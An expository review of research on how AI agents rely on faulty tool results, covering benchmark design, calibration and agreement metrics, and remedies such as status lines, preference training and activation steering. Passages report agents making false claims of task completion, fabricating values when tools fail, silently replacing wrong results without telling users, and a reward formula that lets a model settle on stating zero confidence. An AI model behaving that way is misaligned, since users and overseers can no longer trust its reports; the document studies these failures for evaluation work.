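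Some benchmarks also contain tools that are faulty by accident. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found that a tool in MedAgentBench, a test with medical records, reports that a request "executed successfully" but saves nothing. An agent that looks up the record afterwards will find it missing, but the benchmark has no way to give it credit for correctly reporting the problem.

### Two agents, two rankings

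Planting false tool results is not enough to measure an agent's judgement, because the share of false results can alone decide which agent scores higher. Suppose one agent accepts every tool result and another rejects every result and answers from memory, which is right 60% of the time. Neither agent uses any judgement. On 100 questions with only false results, the accepting agent gets none right and the rejecting agent gets 60. If only 10 of the 100 results are false, the accepting agent gets 90 right and the rejecting agent still gets 60.

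A third agent does have some judgement. It recognises 70% of false results but also mistakes 10% of sound ones for false, and it answers from memory whenever it judges a result false. The table shows the share of correct answers for all three agents, assuming that memory is equally good on every question.

| Share of false results | Accepts everything | Rejects everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
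| 100% | 0% | 60% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 90.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 60% | 96% |

When all tool results are false, the selective agent scores lower than the one that never listens to its tools. When 10% are false, it scores only slightly higher, because its false alarms lower its score nearly as much as its good catches raise it. A single overall score therefore depends on the mix of sound and false results that the designer chose. Separate scores for sound and false results are more useful, because a shop can combine them in the proportions it expects from its own database.

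### What a fair test needs

A test of trust needs both sound and faulty results, assigned to agents at random. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) likewise recommends scoring clean and disturbed runs together, because high accuracy on clean runs hides failures in handling bad results. But even a random mix can mislead. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave eight models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong value in 15% of calls. At that rate, an agent has a 28% chance of getting at least one wrong value in two calls and an 80% chance in ten. Agents make more calls when they are struggling, so the runs with errors are also the harder ones.

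For the open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra, runs with an error were about 26 points less accurate than runs without one. When Adeniji and colleagues compared runs only by whether the first call had gone wrong, which is random and happens before the agent can get into difficulty, the gap shrank to 8.4 points. By the same measure, a wrong first result lowered accuracy by about 7 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 54 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

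The test also needs a baseline without the tool, to show whether a false result replaced a correct answer or supplied one the model didn't have. Yang and colleagues' override and adoption rates differ in this way, and their baseline came from separate runs. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that interpret images, instead had the model give an answer just before each call. In 309 cases that answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, and in 43 of them (13.9%) the model then switched to a wrong answer. Designers who use this method should ask for the answer in a copy of the conversation, because an agent that has just given an answer might be less willing to change it.

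The baseline matters because trust depends on what the agent can work out for itself. Adeniji and colleagues gave five of their models the same calculator for arithmetic problems with small integers and for chemistry problems with numbers such as −46.2465. Three of these models repeated a faulty calculation in 41% to 70% of cases in arithmetic, but none of the five ever did so in chemistry. The share of wrong results that the models went on to use rose from 10.8% in arithmetic to 63.1% in chemistry. When a lookup returned a wrong energy value, they used it in 97% of cases. The planted calculator errors also differed between the two tasks, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but a test with only easy sums would overstate how carefully these models check.

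A benchmark has to count tool calls to detect wasted ones. Otherwise, an agent that answers after one lookup scores the same as one that needs nine. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) caps tool calls and plots the success rate against the cap. If two agents both solve 80% of tasks within ten calls, but one solves 70% within three and the other only 20%, the first has a much larger area under its curve. The count should include tasks with sound tool results and tasks that need no tool, like the controls in ToolFailBench. If the designer knows all the probabilities and costs, an agent's extra cost over the best policy, as Chu and Huang calculate it, is more informative than the number of calls.

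Finally, a benchmark has to record what the agent told the user. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares agents' claims of completion with what happened in the run. Across 108 tasks, all five agents tested made false claims of completion. In the shop example, this record would show whether the agent reported "140, but the lookup returned an error the first time" or only "140".

### How far scores fall with noise

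*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) meets several of these requirements by adding noise to existing benchmarks. Its five types of user noise, derived from logs of real conversations, are vague instructions, contradictory instructions, irrelevant detail, changes of topic, and questions that probe the agent's limits. Its five types of tool noise are failed calls, incomplete results, wrong results, misleading content and unnecessary content.

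A language model writes the noise. The researchers repeatedly revised its instructions to make the noise lower the score of a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3, as much as possible while keeping the task solvable. They then used the final instructions for every agent. Because the tasks stayed solvable, an agent that fails one has missed a way to complete it.

The researchers tested 24 models on a quarter of the tasks in τ²-Bench (the previous version of tau-bench) and VitaBench (everyday service tasks such as deliveries). They also used 500 questions that require several searches, with tool noise only. Each model made four attempts per task. The table shows the success rates for five of the models, all with step-by-step reasoning except GPT-4.1. The last row is the average of all 25 published entries, which include some models both with and without reasoning.

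| Model | τ²-Bench, no noise | Tool noise | User noise | VitaBench, no noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 87% | 56% | 78% | 47% | 34% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 61% | 72% | 53% | 45% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 57% | 65% | 51% | 41% | 41% |
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 68% | 50% | 46% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 30% | 50% | 41% | 31% | 33% |
| Average | 64% | 42% | 56% | 41% | 32% | 33% |

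Wang and colleagues report that noise lowered scores by an average of 20.8% relative to scores without noise. The drop was 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-Bench and 16.8% on the search questions. Models' scores without noise didn't predict how they ranked with it. Qwen3-Max led τ²-Bench without noise but fell behind GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 and o3 when the tools became unreliable.

Two of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its results support. The first, that tool noise harms agents' performance much more than user noise does, holds on τ²-Bench, but on VitaBench the averages are only a point apart. The second is that reasoning doesn't make agents more robust, and in most settings makes them less so. In the published results for τ²-Bench, however, models with reasoning lost about 31% of their score to tool noise, while the others lost about 38%. Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 71% to 48% without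 reasoning and from 73% to 57% with it.

The drop also reflects more than misplaced trust. Failed calls did more damage than any other kind of tool noise, and an agent that receives only an error has no result to trust. The noise is harsher than that in ordinary use, because the researchers selected it for the harm it did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table can't show how the leading models of late 2026 would perform.

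### Right answers that hide a false result

A small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that an agent handled the errors well, either. In *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a workshop paper from the ICML machine learning conference, Mittal (2026) started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Mittal replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue from that point without altering any later results. The study included 3,175 such runs, with three models and six kinds of alteration.

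The agents still gave the correct answer in 87.5% of scored runs. A benchmark that measures only final answers would show this as a modest loss. But the agent both answered correctly and acknowledged that the earlier evidence was wrong in only 32.7% of runs. In another 54.8%, it answered correctly without ever acknowledging the error. The agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually missed false text that read well.

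The choice of model affected recovery the most. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because every run used a question the agent had already solved and every later search returned genuine results, so the agent had a good chance of finding the truth again.

A silent recovery can mean that the agent noticed the error and didn't mention it, or that it happened not to need the altered result. Adeniji and colleagues saw the second in their chemistry task. When a search returned the wrong molecule, four of the models used it in only 10% to 21% of cases, often because they skipped it and looked up the property by the molecule's name. They could avoid the error this way without noticing it. Claude Opus 4.8 replaced a wrong calculator result in 57% of the cases that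 could be decided, without repeating the call or mentioning the discrepancy. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3 and the model continued with 6.

The user gets a correct answer in all of these cases, but nobody learns that the tool is broken.

### Measuring stated confidence

An agent could warn its user by attaching a probability to each answer. These probabilities are calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This kind of calibration concerns only what the agent states, not how it uses a result.

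The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose an agent answers 100 stock questions. It states 90% confidence for 60 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60% confidence for the other 40, of which 26 are right. The first group's accuracy is 75%, so the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is 0.15. The second group's accuracy is 65%, so its gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of zero.

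A low ECE doesn't make the stated confidence useful. This agent is right 71 times out of 100. If it stated 71% for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the shop couldn't tell which answers to check. A second measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Always stating 71% would score 0.5, the same as guessing. The original agent scores only 0.56, so its high confidence is hardly a sign of a correct answer.

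### Search raises confidence, code lowers it

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined how tools affect stated confidence in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. They tested the small model Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a tool but no extra training, and after reinforcement learning had taught it to use the tool. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. They then averaged the model's stated confidence in its wrong answers, using only questions it got wrong in all three settings.

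| Questions | Tool | Without tool | With tool | With tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search, and training it to use search made this worse even as it raised accuracy. Using a code interpreter lowered its confidence in wrong answers, but only to about 87% to 89% at best.

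Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tools' feedback. A faulty program often crashes, which signals an error. A search nearly always returns some pages, and the model may treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right. This explanation is plausible but untested. The two tools were also used on different kinds of questions. Nobody ran the mathematics problems with a search engine or the factual questions with code, so the subject may account for part of the effect.

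### Rewarding honest doubt

The researchers then trained three small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and state a confidence between 0 and 100 with each answer. The difficulty was to find a reward that improves confidence without harming accuracy. An existing formula gives

*c* − λ(*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *q* is the stated confidence as a fraction, and λ sets the weight of the confidence part. With λ = 1, a correct answer with zero confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, and a wrong answer with zero confidence also earns 0. A model that has settled on stating zero confidence thus gains nothing from finding the right answer.

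The 3-billion-parameter model seems to have moved in this direction. On Natural Questions, its ECE was only 0.091 after this training, but it answered 22.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.1% after ordinary search training. This version would have been the best if judged by calibration alone.

Xuan and colleagues therefore designed a reward that keeps correct and wrong answers apart. A correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) and a wrong one earns −β₂*q*². If both weights are 1, a correct answer earns between 1 and 2 and a wrong one between 0 and −1, so being right always pays more. Honesty pays as well. If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

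*p*(2 − (1 − *q*)²) − (1 − *p*)*q*²

If a model has a chance *p* of being right and states a confidence of *q*, the slope of its expected score with respect to *q* is 2*p*(1 − *q*) − 2(1 − *p*)*q* = 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero at *q* = *p*. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right.

The table compares this reward with ordinary search training. The models had trained on questions like those in Natural Questions, while SimpleQA Verified was new to them.

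| Model | Training | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 43.1% | 0.528 | 34.8% | 0.610 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | New reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 61.1% | 0.363 | 40.7% | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | New reward | 69.3% | 0.238 | 40.9% | 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 45.7% | 0.452 | 42.2% | 0.287 |
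| Qwen3-4B | New reward | 45.5% | 0.272 | 41.8% | 0.106 |

Calibration improved in every case, with little or no loss of accuracy. The models' confidence scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better. On SimpleQA Verified, the AUROC of the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 0.702 to 0.763. On the same benchmark, scaling down the ordinary model's confidence reduced its ECE only to 0.583. The improvement carried over to a live web search service, with accuracy within one point of the ordinary version's.

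For mathematics with code, the new reward lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, it fell from 0.692 but was still 0.573. An error of 0.3 on Natural Questions is also large, because stated confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average. The study measured answers and confidence, so it can't show whether the trained models also reject more false pages or search again when they are unsure.

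### When the judge is a model

Final answers and confidence are easy to score, but many questions about trust concern behaviour, such as whether the agent verified the result or drifted from the task. Researchers often use another language model to judge this behaviour, and then test whether two judges agree.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. Adeniji and colleagues wrote a program that detects whether an agent re-checked a tool result, and compared its output with a person's labels for 81 runs. The program and the person agreed on 67 runs, or 82.7%. But the person had found a check in only 6 runs, so a program that always outputs "no check" would have agreed on 75, or 92.6%.

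Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The program reported a check in 16 runs and none in 65. If it had assigned these labels at random, it would have matched the reference labels on "check" in 6/81 × 16/81 = 1.5% of runs and on "no check" in 75/81 × 65/81 = 74.3%. Chance agreement is therefore 75.8%. Observed agreement was 82.7%, so kappa is (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) = 0.29. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and a program that always outputs "no check" gets 0. Most of the errors occurred because the program counted every repeated call as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. People also found the question hard. Two annotators who labelled other runs without seeing the program's verdicts reached a kappa of only 0.29 with each other.

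Kaynar and colleagues ran into the same problem in their study of fabricated answers. They first had two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour, such as retry loops, drifting from the goal and fabrication. The judges chose the same category for 67% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.58. The researchers then gave the judges the correct result of each task and asked only whether the agent's answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure. Agreement on the same runs rose to 94% and kappa to 0.91.

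Agreement is easier with fewer categories, but kappa already allows for much of that. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from these figures, is about 21% for the behaviour categories and 33% for the outcomes. The larger change is that the judges could compare a number with the known value instead of interpreting the agent's conduct. Two judges can still make the same mistake, especially when both come from the same company, so a high kappa shows that a label is repeatable but doesn't show that it is right.

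Even the overall score becomes unstable when the judge also writes its own criteria. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the benchmark LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and the same 95 tasks. In each run, the judge model wrote new criteria for every task and then applied them. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that range came from variation in the agent's own behaviour, but a ten-point difference between two agents could easily be due to chance.

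Their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, uses programs to check facts such as whether a file exists or a record has changed. A model judges only what a program can't, such as whether the agent's confirmation to the user was adequate, and it can't overrule a failed check. The verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases and were too strict in the other 19. The benchmark's developers ran this comparison themselves, on different tasks from those in the audit.

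## What makes agents rely on tools more accurately

A remedy for misplaced trust can be a sentence in the prompt, training, a label on the tool's results, or a program that checks the agent's answer. A test of a remedy, like a benchmark, needs to measure both the errors an agent makes with a faulty tool and its accuracy or cost with a working one.

Whether a remedy reduces errors overall depends partly on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a remedy prevents an error in 10% of cases where the tool's result is wrong, but causes one in 1% of cases where the result is right. In a shop where 2% of stock counts are wrong, it would prevent 2 errors in every 1,000 lookups and cause about 10. It would reduce total errors only if more than one count in eleven were wrong.

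### Three instructions for handling conflicts

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt on six of the models they studied: GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano, Muse Glimmer 30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-30B.

- **Compare.** Identify the claim the answer depends on, compare the tool result with prior knowledge and the constraints of the task, and base the answer on that comparison.
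- **Verify.** If the result conflicts with prior knowledge or the task, make one further check that differs in substance from the original call.
- **Disclose.** If the evidence is inconsistent, give the user the competing claims and the basis for each.

The table shows accuracy with correct tool results and the adoption rate with false ones, averaged over the six models.

| Tool | Measure | No addition | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
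|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search | Adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | Accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent | Adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor | Accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor | Adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

"Verify" has the best balance, since it lowered adoption with all three tools without reducing accuracy. "Compare" lowered adoption further in search and summaries, but it also reduced accuracy. The search figures overstate the effect of all three prompts, because the agents didn't receive planted answers on the same questions under each prompt. On questions where they did, "compare" lowered adoption by 5.3 points, "verify" by 4.0 and "disclose" by 2.9. Even if every avoided false answer became a correct one, "compare"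 would improve overall search accuracy only if more than about 38% of the results were false.

Adoption is a poor measure of whether an agent followed the "disclose" instruction, because an agent that repeats the false answer but clearly presents the conflict has followed it and still counts as having adopted the error.

### Why comparing cost accuracy

Yang and colleagues suspect that "compare" makes agents doubt reliable results. In search, though, nearly all of the loss in accuracy came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models lost 0.1 points on average.

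Qwen seems to have used search less. In runs with false results, it received a planted answer 90% of the time without the addition, but only 49% of the time with "compare". Most likely, the instruction to consult its prior knowledge led it to answer many questions from memory. If it skipped the search on 46% of the questions and was as accurate as before on the rest, it must have got about 49% of the skipped ones right. That is consistent with its 42.3% accuracy without any tool, since it would probably skip questions it found easy.

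The loss with the sub-agent followed a different pattern and was largest for nineteenth-century novels, where accuracy fell from 60.0% to 49.5% and adoption of false claims fell from 33.0% to 11.4%. For scientific papers, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Models have some memory of famous novels that they could compare with the summary, but it wasn't good enough to separate true claims from false ones.

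Comparing the code executor's results with the models' own answers had no downside. These models can do much of the arithmetic themselves, so their own answers are usually right.

The effect of "verify" also varied widely around the average. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of false calculations from 60.4% to 31.3% but had no effect on Gemma's, and it raised Qwen's adoption of false summaries from 42.2% to 49.1%.

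However, the experiment made it unusually difficult for the "verify" prompt to help. A follow-up search returned pages rewritten to support the same wrong answer, a second request to the sub-agent returned the same stored summary, and the harness altered a second program's output by the same factor. Checking could therefore help only if it led the agent to work out or recall the answer itself. The prompt might do better if the agent had an independent second source.

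Zhang and colleagues found the same limit. Sceptical prompts brought only modest gains, and agents that searched again often ended up with the answer they would have given without a tool. In those cases, rejecting false evidence helps only if that answer is right. GPT-4o did far better with no pages than with misleading ones, so it had a lot to gain from rejecting them. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.9 out of 100 with no pages, so it could have rejected every false page and still failed nearly every question.

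### A line that reports failure

When a tool returns nothing usable, the agent only needs a way to report the failure. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to their deployment prompt that required the model to begin its answer with `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. The model had to choose FAILED whenever the tool did not return a usable value, and the instruction listed examples such as an error, a `null`, a redacted placeholder, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape.

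On the 688 questions about bank balances, stock counts and similar records, dishonest answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 answers to 6. The researchers compared this with two plain orders to verify the result:

| Change to the prompt | Dishonest answers | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.10% | | |
| Order to verify, added | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |
| Order to verify, in place of the order to rely on the tool | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
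| Status line, added | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |

Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to the named failure state. A model that has checked a payload and found `#Zx!!` still has an instruction to answer from the tool's value. A plain order to verify doesn't give it an alternative, but the status line does. This fits their earlier result that the same model was almost always honest when the envelope contained the status "error". With the status line, the model writes the missing error signal itself and then answers accordingly.

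The named state may account for only part of the improvement, because the status instruction also describes most of the failures in the test and makes the model decide before it writes an answer. Testing a version with the list of failures but no FAILED option would show how much each part contributes.

The effect was smaller with the prompts that come with ready-made frameworks. Adding the line reduced the share of dishonest answers from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt (on half of the domains), from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'.

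The status line also helps the operator, because a harness can find it with a simple text search. More than 99.6% of answers marked FAILED were honest reports. When the model left the line out, it fabricated in 46% to 49% of cases, so a harness could reasonably hold back any answer without one.

The experiment did not measure how often the line makes an agent reject sound results. Every tool result was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would have had a perfect score. In the test, the line cut dishonest answers to unusable payloads marked "ok" from 18.8% to at most 1.2%. If 2% of a shop's lookups returned such a payload, the line would prevent a dishonest answer in about 0.35% of all lookups. If it also made the agent reject more than about 0.36% of sound results, it would cause more errors than it prevented. A shop may accept more false alarms than that, because an invented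 stock count usually does more damage than an unnecessary "lookup failed", but somebody has to measure the false-alarm rate first.

Kaynar and colleagues tried a more general instruction, to report unavailable data and never fabricate a value that didn't come from a tool. Across their four agents, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and correct answers hardly changed (45.6% and 44.9%). The instruction worked when the tool returned an explicit error. For example, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the operating system denied access to a file. The instruction didn't help when the tool returned only part of the data (fabrication went from 38% to 40%), since an agent that treats half a table as the whole table doesn't detect that it is fabricating.

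### Training on false results

A prompt has to work with the habits a model already has, while training can change them. Yang and colleagues trained three open-weight models on search questions in four ways:

- **Fine-tuning on sound results.** The model learns to imitate 194 successful runs in which the search results were correct.
- **Fine-tuning with recovery.** The examples also include 64 runs in which an agent received a false result and still answered correctly.
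- **Preference training.** The model sees 327 pairs of replies to the same false result and learns to favour the reply that resists it.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes several answers to each question, with correct or false search results, and earns a reward for each correct answer.

The table shows percentage-point changes from the untrained model. The first number in each cell is the change in accuracy when the tool results are correct, and the second is the change in how often the model adopts false results.

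| Model | Sound results only | With recovery | Preference | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | −1.2 / −1.2 | −2.2 / −4.5 | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −11.0 / +12.1 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −0.7 / −1.4 | +0.2 / +2.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −7.2 / −6.1 | −3.6 / +4.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only preference training lowered adoption in all three models, though the reductions for GPT-OSS and Gemma were small enough that they could be due to chance. Fine-tuning the models to imitate example runs did the most harm. It hurt Qwen least, which may be because Qwen generated those runs.

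Yang and colleagues also tried distillation, which trains a smaller model to match a teacher model's word probabilities. Gemma 4 12B's accuracy when given correct search results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and its adoption rate rose slightly.

These training runs used only a few hundred examples each. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, had more success with longer tasks in simulated environments, where an agent talks to a user and calls several tools. Their method gives the model 64 attempts at each task and disturbs up to half of them. Some disturbances affect the user's requests, while others make the tools fail, cut their results short, return false information or add irrelevant detail. Training starts without noise. When the model's success rate on disturbed attempts comes within five points of its rate on clean ones, the noise becomes more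 frequent and more severe. The method scores clean and disturbed attempts separately, so that an attempt isn't scored lower merely because its tools were worse.

Chen and colleagues then tested the models on AgentNoiseBench. Averaged over its three customer-service domains, success rates were:

| Model | Untrained | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7% | 32.9% | 37.6% |
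| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning, and adding noise to the training contributed about five points. The trained agents also did better on benchmarks without noise, so this method passes both halves of the test. However, the training used much the same kinds of noise as the noisy benchmark, and the scores combine the effects of noise from users and from tools. The scores measure completed tasks, so they can't show whether the agents accepted fewer false values.

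The outcomes differed possibly because the agents had different options for dealing with a bad result. Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning began after a fixed search result had come back, so the model had to judge that result mainly by what it remembered. An agent in a longer task can ask the user, try another tool or notice a contradiction later, and training can reward it for doing so.

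Another option is to train a model to state its confidence honestly, but so far researchers have measured how this affects the confidence it states rather than how it relies on tools.

### Detecting an error inside the model

Yang and colleagues used the internal activations of three models to detect false calculations that the models had accepted, with an AUROC between 0.993 and 1.000.

They then tried to use this information to change the model's answers, a method called steering. For 200 problems, they calculated the average difference between the activations after a false tool result and after a correct one. On 100 other problems, they added a multiple of that difference to the activations from the first tool result onwards, intended to strengthen the model's internal representation of the result as false. The table shows the outcomes at four strengths, where 0 means no steering.

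| Model | Strength | Accuracy, correct results | Adoption, false results | Accuracy, false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| | 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| | 0.5 | 99% | 40% | 18% |
| | 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 100% | 28% | 17% |
| | 0.25 | 99% | 25% | 7% |
| | 0.5 | 95% | 29% | 7% |
| | 1 | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100% | 46% | 28% |
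| | 0.25 | 99% | 42% | 29% |
| | 0.5 | 96% | 39% | 28% |
| | 1 | 87% | 31% | 27% |

Gentle steering helped Qwen a little. At a strength of 0.5, Qwen adopted fewer false results but gave fewer correct answers. The share of runs that ended in another wrong answer or no answer rose from 19% to 42%. At full strength, Qwen could barely use a correct result.

Surprisingly, steering Gemma in the opposite direction, towards the activations that follow a correct result, raised its accuracy with false results from 17% to 36% at a strength of 0.5. The measured difference therefore distinguishes false results from correct ones, but steering along it doesn't simply raise or lower the model's distrust.

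Even perfect detection of a false tool result doesn't give the model the right number. To replace a false logarithm, the model has to calculate the true one, and steering doesn't do that for it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between predicting failure and preventing it, without looking inside the model. A simple classifier could predict whether an agent would fail from the text of its first search and the result, with an AUROC of 0.80 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the simple repairs they tried didn't help much.

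An alarm may be more useful to the harness, which could then call an independent tool or warn the user. The harness would need access to the model's activations. A classifier trained on multiplied and divided numbers might also miss other kinds of error.

### Training agents to make fewer calls

The remedies so far aim at false or missing results. CARE-PO, the training method that Ye and colleagues developed, deals with wasted calls. It distinguishes three kinds of waste, which can occur in the same run:

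| Kind of waste | Example | Share of wasteful runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | Confirming a fact again, or splitting one request into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated call | Sending nearly the same query and getting nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Missed evidence | Overlooking a useful link and searching elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

A simple penalty per call would treat all three alike, and would also punish an agent for working on a hard question. CARE-PO therefore gives each training question its own budget. Before training, a judge model takes a successful run and reduces it to the shortest chain of necessary steps. The length of that chain is the budget, and the facts found along the way become a checklist of evidence. A run then earns the reward

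R = [c + (1 − c) × b × E] × [1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u))]

with

u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − E)

Here *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *E* is the share of the checklist the agent found. The partial credit *b* is always below one third, γ sets how strongly the number of calls matters, and tanh is an S-shaped function that stays between −1 and 1. Exact repeats appear twice in *u*, so they are penalized twice.

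For a question with a budget of four calls and γ = 1, an agent that finds all the evidence and answers correctly earns a reward of 1.00 with four calls, 1.23 with two and 0.62 with eight. If four of the eight calls are exact repeats, it earns 0.52. A correct guess without any calls earns 1.00, no more than a correct answer that used the whole budget, because missing evidence lowers the reward. A wrong guess without calls earns nothing. The limits on *b* and on the second bracket ensure that a wrong answer never earns more than a correct one.

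The fixed budget matters because some earlier methods compare each run with the model's own shortest correct run, so the target shrinks as the model makes fewer calls. One such method, OTC-PO, eventually reduced a 27-billion-parameter model to 0.01 calls per question in training. CARE-PO avoided this collapse through its fixed budget and a successful example run that it includes in every group of attempts.

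Users can choose low or high effort with a tag in the prompt, because training penalized each tool call more heavily under the low tag. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen3.5 on the research questions in GAIA.

| Model size | Version | Correct answers | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Untrained | 27.5% | 8.27 |
| | Low effort | 31.9% | 5.01 |
| | High effort | 31.9% | 7.60 |
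| 9 billion | Untrained | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| | Low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| | High effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |
| 27 billion | Untrained | 51.3% | 10.66 |
| | Low effort | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| | High effort | 54.7% | 6.12 |

Tool calls fell by 8% to 59%, and accuracy held steady or improved. The 9-billion-parameter model at low effort processed 67% less text, since each call's result stays in the conversation for later turns. Merely stating a call budget in the prompt led the untrained 9-billion-parameter model to make slightly more calls (8.50) and answer fewer questions correctly (35.4%).

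CARE-PO mostly taught the model to get out of loops. More than half of the calls it saved came from runs that had previously reached the 20-call limit, and nearly all of those runs had ended in wrong answers, which helps explain how an agent can search less without losing accuracy. A judge model classified 58% of the eliminated calls as repeats and 20% as bringing no new information. Only part of that 20% was needless confirmation of known facts.

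The judge rated another 21% of the eliminated calls as necessary. This did no visible harm on GAIA, but the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on all four sets of shorter questions, which leave fewer calls to cut. On one set, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. The other two model sizes showed no significant loss.

Ye and colleagues trained and tested their agents with live web search but did not deliberately introduce faults. An agent that has learned to stop early might accept a false page that one more search would have exposed. When Zhang and colleagues let correct pages return after misleading early results, Qwen2.5-7B recovered most of its accuracy by continuing to search. A penalty on every call discourages these additional searches.

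Two simpler measures also reduce wasted calls. A harness can force the agent to stop after several useless results. Developers can also prompt the agent to stop once it has met the requirements, though it may then skip a file it needs.

### Labels that state how reliable a result is

Tool providers may help only slightly by marking doubtful results. Yang and colleagues labelled their false search results and told the six models to consider the labels. The models adopted 75.4% of the planted answers without labels, 70.3% when reliability was labelled "low" and 74.9% when it was labelled "high". With numerical reliability labels, they adopted 71.5% at 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. The rate varied even less when the label named Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source, from 71.1% to 72.4%. None of the labels had a clear effect when the prompt didn't mention them.

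The agent still adopted 71.5% of answers from a source marked as 10% reliable, so it hardly used the label. But it had little opportunity to use it, because all the pages in a run carried the same label and supported the same wrong answer, leaving no better source to choose. A label may work better when reliable and unreliable results appear side by side.

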